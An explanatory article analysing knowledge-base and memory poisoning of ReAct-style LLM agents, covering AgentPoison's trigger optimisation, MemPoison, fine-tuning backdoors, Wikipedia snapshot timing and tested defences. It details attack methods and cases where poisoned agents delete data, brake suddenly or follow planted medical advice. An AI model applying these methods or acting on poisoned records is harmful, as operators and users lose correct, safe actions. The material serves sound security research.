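# Knowledge-base poisoning of ReAct-style agents: what an attacker needs and how agents differ from chatbots

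## How a ReAct-style agent uses retrieved records, and what a threat model must state

Knowledge-base poisoning is an attack on AI systems that look things up before they answer or act. Such a system searches its knowledge base, a store of documents or records, and copies the entries closest to the task into the text that a language model reads. An attacker who gets a few entries into the store can change the system's output without access to the model. The harm depends on what the system can do. A system that only writes answers will give a wrong one, while an agent, which is a language model that can also call tools, may pay the wrong person or delete a patient's record.

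Many agents work in a loop known as ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Outside text can enter the loop many times, and each step builds on all the text before it.

### The loop

In a ReAct-style agent the model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search or a tool call, reads the result (the observation), and starts again. Suppose a shop runs such an agent to handle returns, and a customer asks for a refund on order 4417. An invented trace might go like this:

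| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The refund depends on the delivery date, so find that first. | Look up order 4417 | Delivered 3 March |
| 2 | Now the length of the return window. | Search the policy pages | 30 days from delivery |
| 3 | Today is 20 March, which is day 17. The order qualifies. | Issue the refund | Refund sent |

An ordinary agent picks an action from a set A, given its context c, which is everything it has seen and done so far. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the loop by expanding this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. A thought is an element of L. It doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation; it is only added to the context for the next step. An action from A changes or fetches something, and the result is also added to the context. So a sentence that enters the context at step 2 is still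 there at every later step.

ReAct aims to tie the model's reasoning to sources. Yao and colleagues labelled 200 runs by hand on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons in writing but cannot look anything up, and invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of its failures. They accounted for none of ReAct's failures, but 23% of those came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. A ReAct agent makes up less because it relies on what it reads, so anyone who can edit that material has some influence over the agent.

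### Retrieving records

Yao and colleagues also gave the model one to six example traces written by people. A developer who works this way controls every word the model is meant to imitate. Many later agents instead fetch their examples from a store, and often add to it as they run. A store that the agent writes to and reads in later sessions is its memory. Examples in a store can come from sources the developer doesn't control.

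The records usually form a set D of key-value pairs. The key describes a situation, typically an earlier task, and the value holds the information worth retrieving. In a harmless example from *Reflection-Based Memory For Web navigation Agents* (2025), the key is a request to search a certain website for a recipe that takes under 30 minutes, and the value is the lesson that the site has no filter for preparation time. For each new task, that system retrieves the five closest lessons.

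"Closest" has an exact meaning. An embedder E, a model that turns text into a vector, maps the query q and every key k into the same space, and the system scores each key by cosine similarity:

sim(q, k) = E(q)·E(k) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(k)‖)

The K records with the highest scores form the retrieved set E_K(q, D). They go into the prompt beside the query, and the model produces the next action:

a = LLM(q, E_K(q, D))

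This formulation comes from Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), who introduced the AgentPoison attack. (Their text has "minimum" similarity where it should have "maximum".) They point out that agents typically use a single embedder for queries and keys, whereas ordinary passage retrieval tends to use two. With one embedder, a key that repeats a user's query verbatim gets the same vector, so even an attacker who has never seen the embedder can make a poisoned record much more likely to be retrieved by accurately guessing what users will ask.

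Top-K retrieval also ranks records, so a poisoned record, meaning one that the attacker wrote or caused the system to write, only has to outrank the honest records near one kind of query. Even a very large store may have few of these.

Some agents retrieve records once at the start of a task, while others retrieve at every step, using the growing history as the query. Neither approach changes the model's weights. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026), which builds on the ReAct loop, describes retrieved experience as extra context for choosing actions without changing the model's parameters.

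### Passages and demonstrations

An agent can retrieve quite different kinds of records. A retrieved passage supplies a fact, such as the length of the return window (30 days). A retrieved demonstration records an earlier task and its solution, which the model is meant to follow as an example. In the shop, it might show the agent looking up a delivery date, checking the policy and issuing a refund.

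Poisoning them does different things. If an attacker changes the passage to read 90 days, the agent still looks up the delivery date, still does the subtraction, and goes wrong on late returns. If the attacker plants a demonstration in which the agent refunds an order straight away because the customer sounded certain, the next run may skip the lookup altogether. Nothing in that record need be false, so checking facts would not catch it. (The recipe-site lesson sits somewhere between the two, since it is a fact that serves as advice.)

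Demonstrations can strongly steer an agent. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026), a small open model, Ministral 3-8B, solved 4.48% of the household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld when it had no examples. With four retrieved traces in the prompt and no training, it solved 64.18%. Performance also depended heavily on how well the examples matched the task. On the harder task types, the same model solved 65.03% when the store covered every type, but only 7.11% when the store held only traces of easier ones.

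An older result, more critical of ReAct, points the same way. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) varied the parts of ReAct prompts to see which ones affected performance. Moving all the thoughts to the front, so that reasoning no longer alternated with action, raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 46.6%. Replacing the thoughts with irrelevant filler gave a success rate of 30%. But when both examples in the prompt came from a different task type, success rates across all four models fell from 23.3–56.6% to 0–6.6%. They concluded that the models were imitating the nearest example and that the written reasoning contributed little. The study used a single text game and models from early 2024, two of which were tested on only 60 tasks, so it doesn't settle whether reasoning helps agents in general.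 It is still a reason not to count on the thought step as a safeguard against poisoning, because a model that copies the form of an example may also copy its bad reasoning.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the copying directly in agents for health records, driving and network security. The more a new task resembled the task in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembled the output in that record. They call this experience-following. The agent copies mistakes as well as successes, and when it saves its new output, a copied mistake becomes an example for later tasks. With no attacker involved, the health-records agent scored 13.04% when it stored everything it did and 38.86% when it kept only what passed a strict check against the right answers. An attacker who plants a record exploits the same mechanism deliberately. The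 attack in *MemoryGraft* (2025) is based on the assumption that an agent treats whatever it retrieves as a past success and cannot tell a malicious success from an honest one.

None of these experiments used a frontier model of late 2026. A model that can do the task unaided presumably needs its examples less, and may copy them less, but these results don't measure how much less.

### What a threat model must state

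A threat model describes what the attacker can do, knows and wants. Without one, an attack's success rate means very little, because almost any agent will fail against an attacker with enough access.

A threat model must first state the attacker's write access, meaning any ability to get content into the store, directly or through the agent. Chen and colleagues allow their attacker to insert records into the database. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), the attacker is an ordinary user who can only send queries, as many as the rate limits permit, and hope that the agent saves the intended content. The attacker in *Hidden in Memory* (2026) cannot send queries and has to plant text in a web page, email or shared file that the victim's assistant will read.

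A threat model must also state whether the attacker has access to the embedder and, separately, to the model. An attacker with the embedder can compute how close a planned key will be to likely queries, and adjust its wording until it ranks high enough to be retrieved. An attacker with the model can test whether a retrieved record produces the wanted action. *Hidden in Memory* assumes an attacker with access to neither, nor to the system prompt, the memory-writing component or the contents of the store. The attacker in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) uses trial interactions and the agent's public documentation.

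A threat model must also state whether the attacker has any control over the victim's query, which is easy to overlook. Some attacks rely on a trigger, a word or phrase in the user's query that causes the poisoned records to be retrieved. If the attacker has to supply the trigger, they must be able to insert text into other people's messages, which is a strong assumption. If users type the phrase anyway, the assumption is mild, but the attacker has less freedom to choose a phrase that retrieves the records well. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, rule out any interference with victims' queries but assume that all users share one memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* excludes shared memory, so a success rate from one setting is weak evidence about the other.

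A threat model must also state the attacker's aim and what must stay the same so that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues write both as probabilities. Let D′ be the store with the poisoned records in it, and q + x a query that contains the trigger x. The attacker wants LLM(q + x, E_K(q + x, D′)) to equal the malicious action as often as possible, and LLM(q, E_K(q, D′)) to equal the normal action for every query without the trigger. An attack that ruins all refunds will be noticed quickly, but one that affects only a single product line or customer might last for months.

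Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. These categories cover most of the above, but they don't separately include control of the victim's query, an assumption that often determines whether a retrieval attack scenario is plausible.

### Points of entry

A plain chatbot, meaning a model that answers in text and has no tools or data store, receives input while running only from the messages its user types or pastes. An outside attacker has to get the user to paste something in, and the result is text on that user's screen. Many products called chatbots now search the web and keep notes about their users, so they count as agents or retrieval systems in this comparison.

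In single-pass retrieval, the system fetches documents once, puts them in the prompt and answers. A poisoned document can affect the answer only if it ranks in the top K in that one search, which uses the user's own wording. A successful attack produces a false answer, which a person still has to believe and act on.

The ReAct-style agent reads much more, because documents, demonstrations and the result of every tool call enter its context. It also writes its own search queries, so a sentence it reads at step 2 can affect what it searches for at step 3. If it has a memory, text from today's task can reappear in a different task next month. Finally, the agent takes an action, such as issuing the refund.

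Chu explains the difference between agents and chatbots in terms of trust. Software usually passes tool results to the model without indicating how much to rely on them, so a stranger's web page can carry as much weight as the developer's instructions. This explanation seems right. Chu also claims that input and output filters are enough for a model without memory or tools, but this overrates filters, since the same survey lists jailbreaks and backdoors against such models.

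The point of entry also affects whether the attacker's text persists. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) planted triggers in different parts of an agent's workflow and found that, with a GPT-based model, they persisted in 43.58% of attacks on planning, 60.28% of attacks through tools and 77.97% of attacks through memory.

An agent offers more entry points for poisoned documents than a single-pass system does, but it can also search again, which a single-pass system cannot, and may find an accurate source that contradicts the poisoned one. Whether a single poisoned document does more damage to an agent therefore has to be measured.

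### Backdoors planted in training

An attacker can also compromise an agent before deployment by planting a backdoor in the model's weights. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears, then does what the attacker trained it to do. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) built backdoors into ReAct-style agents by mixing poisoned traces into the fine-tuning data, which is used to adapt a trained model to a task.

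The shopping agent, based on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, learned to favour one brand. In one version the trigger was in the user's request, and in another it appeared only in the search results that the agent read. Fifty poisoned traces, 12.5% of the data for the shopping task, gave success rates of 100% and 78% respectively. Clean models already bought the brand in 7% to 9% of the search-result tests, so the poisoning does not account for all of the 78%. With five poisoned traces, the rates were 37% and 17%. Another variant altered only the intermediate steps, so that the agent always called one particular translation tool but the translations were still correct.

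From the outside, a backdoor in a model's weights looks a lot like store poisoning, but to plant one the attacker must supply training data that somebody will use, or do the training. Poisoning a store requires neither, since, as Dong and colleagues note, the agent uses the records only as examples at run time. However, a poisoned record has no effect unless it is retrieved, whereas every copy of the weights contains the backdoor.

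Cleanup also differs between a poisoned store and a backdoored model. An operator can delete a bad record, and Chu observes that an attack through memory leaves entries an auditor could find, while an attack in the weights does not. Yang and colleagues tested an existing detection method on their backdoored agents. With its threshold set to raise false alarms on 5% of clean cases, it missed between 83% and 100% of the poisoned ones. Replacing the model would remove such a backdoor, but it would leave a poisoned store unchanged, and the new model could still read the bad records. The store can still be hard to audit, because an auditor has to know what to look for if the poisoned record resembles an ordinary successful refund.

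### The stages of an attack

According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, an attack on memory succeeds only if the agent writes the entry, a later session retrieves it, and the agent then treats it as trusted knowledge. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes the period between writing and retrieval, when the entry lies dormant until a user asks for something similar, such as sending an email, and it is added to the prompt as one of K retrieved memories. It also helps to separate the agent's reasoning from its actions, because an agent can adopt the bad reasoning and still fail to carry it out if a permission check refuses a payment or a tool call breaks.

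That gives four stages: written, retrieved, adopted in the reasoning, carried out. The chance that an attack gets all the way through is a product in which each rate counts only the cases that survived the stage before:

P(all four) = P(written) × P(retrieved, given written) × P(adopted, given retrieved) × P(carried out, given adopted)

The following figures for the shop are invented. The attacker's record gets into the store in 80% of attempts. Once it is there, the agent retrieves it for 50% of refund requests. When the agent retrieves the record, it follows the record's reasoning 60% of the time, and the refund then goes through 75% of the time. The product is 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.18. In the terms studies usually report, write success is 80%, retrieval success is 50%, and end-to-end success, the share of test cases in which the attacker's final effect occurs, is 18%. An attacker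 who can insert records directly skips the first factor, which raises end-to-end success to 22.5%.

These rates are for one request, but a poisoned record stays in the store and can affect later ones, so even a modest rate per request can give a high chance of at least one success. If ten refund requests come in and their outcomes are independent, a record already in the store succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.775¹⁰, or about 92%. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, because similar requests tend to succeed or fail together.

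Published rates for each stage cannot always be multiplied to get an overall success rate. Studies differ on what counts as successful retrieval. Chen and colleagues require all K retrieved records to be poisoned, and a looser rule would give a higher rate for the same attack. In their results, a later stage can also succeed more often than the one before it. In one test on a health-records agent, retrieval succeeded in 100% of cases and the agent wrote the target reasoning in 21.5%, but it issued the final command to delete data in 65.6%. Presumably the agent's code could contain the deletion even when its written reasoning lacked the expected sentence.

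## AgentPoison: direct write access to a ReAct agent's knowledge base

AgentPoison, by Chen and colleagues, assumes the attacker can write directly to an agent's knowledge base. The attacker adds a few records and chooses a trigger that makes the agent retrieve and imitate them. Without the trigger, the agent should work as usual, so the operator has no reason to investigate.

### What the attacker needs

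Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can insert a few key-value pairs. Each key is an ordinary query with the trigger added, and each value is a solution that ends in the action the attacker wants. The attacker also has white-box access to the embedder, meaning a full copy they can use to calculate how each word of a query affects its vector. The trigger must appear in the victim's query. The attacker doesn't have to train or fine-tune any model.

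The attacker also needs to know roughly where the honest records lie to find a trigger that moves queries away from them. This takes read access to the store or a sample of similar data. The attacker tests candidate triggers on the agent's language model too, but only needs to sample its outputs.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get write access if a third-party retrieval service hosts the store, or if an operator fills it from an unverified source. But anyone who controls the host can already read queries and swap results, so they hardly need an optimised trigger except to hide what they are doing. Another customer of the same host would normally have no access to the victim's records. The assumption of write access fits better where many people contribute to one store, or where an employee with ordinary editing rights turns hostile.

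For the unverified source, Chen and colleagues say that an attacker can easily edit Wikipedia, but the work they cite supports a narrower claim. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note that editors often revert vandalism within a few minutes, so a badly timed edit achieves very little. However, Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and publishes full snapshots instead. If a snapshot includes a malicious edit, the edit stays in that copy permanently, even if an editor later removes it from the live page.

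The timing is predictable. The English edition starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the copying process works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady rate. If t₀ is the start of the snapshot, an attacker can estimate when the process will reach article i from how long it took last time:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Carlini and colleagues found that these predictions were mostly right to within about 30 minutes, though the true copying times were uncertain by a similar amount. They also found that about 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit. From this, they estimated that a well-timed edit would get into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Across the language editions they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

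The researchers made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons, and inferred revert times from 18 months of edit history. They also chose the best timing with hindsight and ignored bans and rate limits, so nobody could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia at once. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and an attacker with a particular target can keep trying.

Their concern was training data, but a knowledge base built from the same snapshot would also contain the edit until the operator rebuilt it. AgentPoison would still be hard to carry out this way, because the attacker would have to guess which articles the operator will use, and the edit would have to contain a question, an odd phrase and a worked answer that all end up in one record. Such an edit would look like vandalism, whereas a false date can pass for an honest mistake.

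The attack's most demanding assumption is that the user's query will contain the trigger. Chen and colleagues measure what happens when it does, but they don't say who puts the trigger there, and a user would not type the optimised phrases by chance. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tests for attacks on agents, suggests that a dishonest prompt-writing service or someone who intercepts the user's messages could add a trigger. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests hiding it in a web page or email that the user asks the agent to summarise. It also suggests fitting the phrase to the victim's habits.

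An attacker who can alter a user's message could add an instruction to it. When Zhang and colleagues did that, agents called the attacker's tool in 72.68% of tests on average. For such an attacker, the main benefit of poisoning the knowledge base is probably concealment, since a few odd words attract less attention than an order to delete a database. The attack makes more sense if the trigger arrives in a document the agent reads, but Chen and colleagues put it in the query.

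### How the trigger steers retrieval

The attacker wants every query containing the trigger to land in one remote region of the embedding space, close to the poisoned records and far from the benign ones. In an invented two-dimensional example, an angle describes each vector. A refund query sits at 10°, and the benign records sit at 5°, 20° and 40°. Adding the trigger moves the query to 120°. The poisoned records' keys contain the same trigger, so they are nearby, at 118° and 123°.

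One trigger phrase can serve both of the attacker's aims. With the trigger, the query has a cosine similarity of cos 2° = 0.999 with the closer poisoned record and only cos 80° = 0.17 with the closest honest one. Without it, the best score a poisoned record can get is cos 108° = −0.31, so poisoned records stay out of the results.

To find such a phrase, the attacker takes a sample Q of ordinary queries and groups the honest keys into N clusters with centres c₁, …, c_N. Four quantities, called losses, measure how bad a candidate trigger x is. The uniqueness loss is minus the average distance from the triggered queries to the cluster centres:

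L_uni(x) = −(1 / N|Q|) Σₙ Σ_q ‖E(q + x) − cₙ‖

Lowering it pushes triggered queries away from the honest records. Distance alone isn't enough, because triggered queries could scatter in all directions and the attacker would need a poisoned record near each one. The compactness loss measures how far they lie from their own average, Ē(x):

L_cpt(x) = (1 / |Q|) Σ_q ‖E(q + x) − Ē(x)‖

Lowering this pulls them together, so a handful of records can cover them all. The target generation loss concerns the language model. It is minus the average probability that the model takes the malicious action a* after seeing the triggered query and the records retrieved from the poisoned store D′:

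L_tar(x) = −(1 / |Q|) Σ_q p(a* | q + x, E_K(q + x, D′))

Finally, the coherence loss measures how unnatural the query reads with the trigger in it. A small model, GPT-2, gives each token wᵢ (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it, and the loss is high if those probabilities are low:

L_coh(x) = −(1 / T) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens. The attacker then minimises L_uni + λL_cpt, where λ sets the balance between the two, while keeping L_tar and L_coh below chosen limits. (Chen and colleagues list the limit on L_tar as 0.8. Since L_tar is never above zero, that limit would have no effect as written, so they presumably mean an average probability of at least 0.8.)

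A trigger consists of whole tokens, so the attacker can't adjust it smoothly and has to try replacing tokens. The search starts from several phrases that a language model writes to suit the agent's task. Each round picks a token at random and uses the embedder's gradients to estimate which substitutions would most improve the position of the triggered queries. It keeps the 500 best substitutions and samples 100 of them, favouring those that read naturally. It then drops any that don't meet the limit on L_tar, unless they improve on the previous round, and carries the best phrases forward.

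The gradients are the reason for the white-box assumption. The language model needs no such access, because the attacker can count how often it takes the malicious action. Chen and colleagues prove that this works with a number of samples

N ≥ (64 / ε²)(2d ln(12/ε) + ln(4/γ))

where ε is the allowed error, γ is the chance of exceeding it, and d measures how complex the problem is. The guarantee is loose. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, even d = 1 requires about 89,000 samples. An attacker would in practice use far fewer and accept the risk of a worse trigger.

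### The test on a ReAct agent

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a ReAct agent that answers StrategyQA questions, which require several steps of common-sense reasoning. The agent's knowledge base held 10,000 Wikipedia passages, to which they added four poisoned records (0.04%). They used a five-token trigger and report a test set of 229 questions.

AgentPoison's experiments used two language models, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA3-70b, and two embedders. The contrastive embedder was trained on matching and mismatching pairs of texts, and the other was trained jointly with a language model. Retrieval counts as a success only if every retrieved record is poisoned. All figures are percentages.

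| Model and embedder | Retrieval success | Target reasoning, given retrieval | End-to-end success | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy on clean queries after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 65.5 | 73.6 | 58.6 | 66.7 | 65.7 |
| GPT-3.5, jointly trained | 64.7 | 54.7 | 70.7 | 59.6 | 57.6 |
| LLaMA3-70b, contrastive | 58.4 | 22.5 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| LLaMA3-70b, jointly trained | 66.7 | 21.7 | 72.5 | 51.0 | 47.0 |

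The poisoned demonstrations include a reasoning step that treats the trigger's presence as a reason for the answer. The attack first shows up in the agent's thought, when the agent repeats that step in its own reasoning, which is called "target reasoning". The agent then gives a wrong or unhelpful answer, such as saying that it doesn't know.

A plain chatbot has no knowledge base, so the odd phrase in the same query would not retrieve any poisoned entries. A single-pass system, which retrieves once and then answers, would be exposed to the same retrieval attack. Chen and colleagues didn't test one on these questions, so their results don't show whether the agent's loop reduces or increases the damage.

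The GPT-3.5 results may come from fewer than 229 questions. No whole number of questions out of 229 gives 66.7% or 58.6%, but 66 and 58 out of 99 do. Unless the figures average several runs, GPT-3.5 probably answered about 100 questions, so the drop in clean accuracy from 66.7% to 65.7% would be a difference of one question.

To see what each loss contributes, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time, using GPT-3.5 and the contrastive embedder:

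| Version of the attack | Retrieval success (%) | End-to-end success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 65.5 | 58.6 | 65.7 |
| Without uniqueness | 25.5 | 42.0 | 57.1 |
| Without compactness | 38.6 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Without target generation | 57.1 | 45.9 | 62.0 |
| Without coherence | 67.7 | 52.8 | 67.1 |

The two geometric losses account for most of the retrieval success, as the map of angles would suggest. The coherence loss slightly lowers retrieval but makes the trigger phrase more natural. It is less clear whether tuning the trigger to the language model helps. Dropping that loss lowered end-to-end success by 13 points here, but raised it from 58.3% to 83.6% on the health-records agent. An attacker with no access to the model may therefore be at little disadvantage.

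### Sudden stops and deleted records

The other two agents' actions have more serious consequences. One plans a self-driving car's movements using a store of 23,000 past driving situations. Chen and colleagues added 20 records and used a six-token trigger to make the car stop suddenly. With GPT-3.5 and the contrastive embedder, the attack succeeded at retrieval in 80.0% of cases. The planned path then strayed too far from the correct one over the next three seconds in 56.8% of cases.

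Chen and colleagues made these records from real situations in which stopping was correct, changing nothing except to add the trigger phrase. After seeing several examples that paired the phrase with stopping, the agent wrongly treated the phrase as a reason to stop. The records were unusually well hidden because an auditor who checked each action against its situation would find no error.

The health-records agent writes code to query a hospital database, and the attack aimed to make it issue a command to delete data. With the same model and type of embedder, a two-token trigger achieved 98.9% retrieval and 58.3% end-to-end success. The agent's memory originally held four records. Almost every attack worked against such a small memory, so Chen and colleagues enlarged it to 700 records to make the test harder. They then added two poisoned records, about 0.29% of the memory, which is well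 above the rate of under 0.1% that they give for all three agents.

### What the success rates count

AgentPoison reports in its abstract an average attack success rate above 80% on each agent. That figure matches the retrieval success rate, which averaged 81.2% across all agents and configurations, but end-to-end success averaged only 62.6%. Even for retrieval, the claim does not hold for each agent, because the ReAct agent's four results average about 64%.

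A more basic problem with the ReAct agent's end-to-end figure is that it counts any wrong or unhelpful answer as a success for the attacker, including the agent's ordinary mistakes. Chen and colleagues also tested BadChain, an older attack whose trigger is a phrase of rare words that isn't tuned for retrieval. With LLaMA3 and the jointly trained embedder, BadChain's retrieval success was 1.2% and the agent never produced the target reasoning, yet its end-to-end success was 45.1%. The same agent gets 49% of the questions wrong when nobody is attacking it.

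A rough correction is to subtract the error rate with no attack from the end-to-end rate. For GPT-3.5 and the contrastive embedder, that is 58.6 − 33.3, or about 25 percentage points. The other three configurations give about 30, 20 and 24 points. Four records in 10,000 therefore did real damage, but the increase in errors was much smaller than the headline figures.

With LLaMA3, the attack caused little of that damage in the intended way. In the jointly trained configuration, 72.5% of cases ended in a bad answer, but only 14.5% (0.667 × 0.217) involved successful retrieval followed by the target reasoning. Perhaps the strange demonstrations disrupted the model's reasoning without steering it toward the target. That would matter a great deal to an attacker who wants a particular answer, but hardly at all to one who only wants wrong answers.

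Deletion is a better test, since an agent is unlikely to delete data by accident. With LLaMA3 and the contrastive embedder, BadChain retrieved only poisoned records in 31.1% of cases and AgentPoison in 100%, yet both achieved deletion in 65.6%, so one poisoned record among clean ones may be enough. Chen and colleagues counted retrieval as successful only when every retrieved record was poisoned, because some agents pick out a single record from those retrieved and some defences process each record separately before combining the results.

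### Transfer, single records and defences

White-box access matters less if a trigger built on one embedder works on another. Chen and colleagues optimised triggers on five public embedders and tested each trigger on the others and on an OpenAI embedder that they could access only through its API. They report that triggers generally transferred well, and best between embedders with similar training. An attacker could then build the trigger on a public embedder and hope that the victim's is similar.

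Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why some embedders are easier targets. Certain embedders map all text to vectors within a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences get high similarity scores. When they tested a related attack on eight embedders, triggers tended to transfer better to those with more tightly clustered vectors. An operator could consider this when choosing an embedder, though the tests show only a correlation and didn't directly examine the cause.

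The project page for *AgentPoison* (2024) reports a success rate of 60% or more with only one poisoned record and a one-token trigger. The experiments behind this claim varied the number of records and the trigger length separately. A single record achieved 62.0% retrieval on average with a four-token trigger, and a one-token trigger achieved 79.0% with 32 records. Both figures are for retrieval only. Under the strict rule, a single poisoned record can succeed only if the agent retrieves one record at a time, because otherwise the other retrieved records are unpoisoned.

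Chen and colleagues also tested two defences that act on the user's query. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, and rephrasing has a model reword the query before the agent uses it. Neither helped the ReAct agent, where the end-to-end attack success rate was 61.2% with the filter and 62.0% with rephrasing, against 58.6% in the main test. For the driving agent, the rate fell a little, from 56.8% to 47.2% with the filter and 50.0% with rephrasing.

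Rephrasing did protect the health-records agent, cutting the attack's end-to-end success rate to 17.0%, from 58.3% in the main test. That result appears only in an appendix, while the main text describes the attack as resilient to both defences. The trigger may explain why rephrasing worked here. Queries containing the health-records trigger had a perplexity of 505, compared with about 77 for the ReAct agent and 15 for the driving agent. A rewording model is likely to drop or replace a phrase that fits so poorly.

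Some of these comparisons are unreliable. When Chen and colleagues made small changes to the ReAct trigger, retrieval rose from 65.5% to between 84.9% and 92.9%, and accuracy on clean queries fell to around 50%. Clean queries contain no trigger, so changing the trigger shouldn't affect them. The robustness tests probably differed from the main test in some other way.

### Memory systems that select what they store

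AgentPoison relies on the store keeping the attacker's text exactly as written, but in many newer memory systems, a language model extracts what seems worth keeping from each conversation and rewrites it before storing it. Wang and colleagues retested AgentPoison on three such systems (A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0) and on a plain store that keeps text verbatim.

In the adapted version of the attack, the attacker could only talk to the agent. Each of three agents (a personal assistant, a medical adviser and a financial analyst) started with 2,000 unpoisoned entries and answered 100 test questions. The attacker could normally plant one poisoned entry, in a single turn of conversation.

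Their measures differ from those of Chen and colleagues. Write success means both the trigger and the malicious content survive into memory, though not necessarily together. Retrieval success means the poisoned entry ranks first, and end-to-end success means the agent's final response follows it. Retrieval and end-to-end success are both shares of all triggered queries, so multiplying the columns would count the same failures twice. Each cell lists percentages for the personal, medical and financial agents, in that order.

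| Store | AgentPoison: write success | AgentPoison: retrieval success | AgentPoison: end-to-end success | MemPoison: end-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain store | 100 / 100 / 100 | 83 / 59 / 43 | 72 / 51 / 43 | 99 / 94 / 92 |
| A-Mem | 87 / 12 / 32 | 54 / 10 / 11 | 31 / 8 / 6 | 89 / 90 / 90 |
| LangMem | 63 / 79 / 46 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 83 / 77 / 79 |
| Mem0 | 57 / 7 / 1 | 3 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 95 / 94 / 91 |

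On LangMem and Mem0, AgentPoison's success rate fell to between 0% and 2%. In the medical agent with LangMem, the trigger and the malicious content both got into memory in 79% of attempts, but the agent never retrieved the poisoned entry first. Wang and colleagues explain that the trigger has no logical connection to the content beside it, so the memory system may discard the trigger as noise, store it in a separate entry, or reword it so that it no longer matches the query.

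This makes the 2024 figures a poor guide to what someone can achieve by talking to an agent with selective memory. It doesn't refute the original result, because an attacker with direct write access bypasses the selection step.

Selective memory does not solve the problem either, as the last column shows. Wang and colleagues' attack, MemPoison, keeps the geometry of AgentPoison, using one loss to cluster triggered texts and another to keep them away from benign ones. It also makes the trigger resemble the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to copy names unchanged when they rewrite text. It then joins the trigger and the malicious content in a sentence where each depends on the other, so that the memory system stores them as one fact.

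Removing the joining sentence reduced end-to-end success on Mem0 from over 90% to zero for all three agents. The personal assistant's rate fell from 95% to 68% without the resemblance to a name. Three-token triggers worked best because memory systems were more likely to shorten or reword longer ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested rewording and perplexity filtering on new entries as they were stored, whereas Chen and colleagues had applied these defences only to queries. Rewording both the new entries and later queries reduced AgentPoison's success rate to 0% with all four rewording models, while MemPoison's remained between 77% and 89%. A perplexity filter on new entries stopped AgentPoison completely at the filter's two strictest settings. At the strictest setting, MemPoison still succeeded 40% of the time, and the filter rejected so many legitimate entries that the agent's accuracy fell.

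A test on Hermes Agent, an open-source assistant with long-term memory, gave the most encouraging result for defenders. The agent's own language model decides what to remember. The attacker presented a harmful medical recommendation as a personal preference, then opened a new session and asked about it using the trigger. Several models followed the planted advice every time. GPT-5.4 followed it in 71% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 12%, mostly because Claude rarely stored it.

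In an earlier test, where a separate memory system stored the content and Claude only answered from what it retrieved, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. The comparison isn't exact because the agents and the planted content differed, but it suggests that a model can be quite good at refusing to store bad advice and much worse at ignoring it once it is in memory. If so, direct write access is even more useful to an attacker than it looks, because it skips the storage step, where the strongest model resisted best.

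### Poisoning without an optimised trigger

Zhang and colleagues removed most of the attacker's advantages. Their attacker can't see inside the store or the embedder and doesn't optimise a trigger. The attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent produce a bad plan, which the agent saves with its task history. Later, an agent facing a similar task may retrieve that plan as a demonstration. The attack succeeds if the agent calls a tool the attacker has already added to the agent's toolkit.

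On its own, this worked in 7.92% of tests on average across 13 language models, the lowest figure for any attack in the benchmark. The rate was 10.00% for GPT-4o, 19.75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.85% for LLaMA3-70B. The highest rate, 25.65%, was for LLaMA3.1-8B, but that figure is hard to interpret because the model completed under 1% of its ordinary tasks. The benchmark records only the final tool call, so when an attack failed, it can't show whether the agent didn't retrieve the poisoned plan or retrieved it but didn't follow it.

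Memory poisoning looks more useful when combined with instructions in the user's prompt, where it probably adds about five points to the average success rate. Zhang and colleagues ran their mixed attacks with the strongest of five injection styles, which achieved 78.38% alone and 83.02% with memory poisoning added. The average for all five styles was 72.68%, so using it as the baseline would overstate the gain. When they paired memory poisoning with instructions hidden in tool results, the rate was slightly lower than for the hidden instructions alone.

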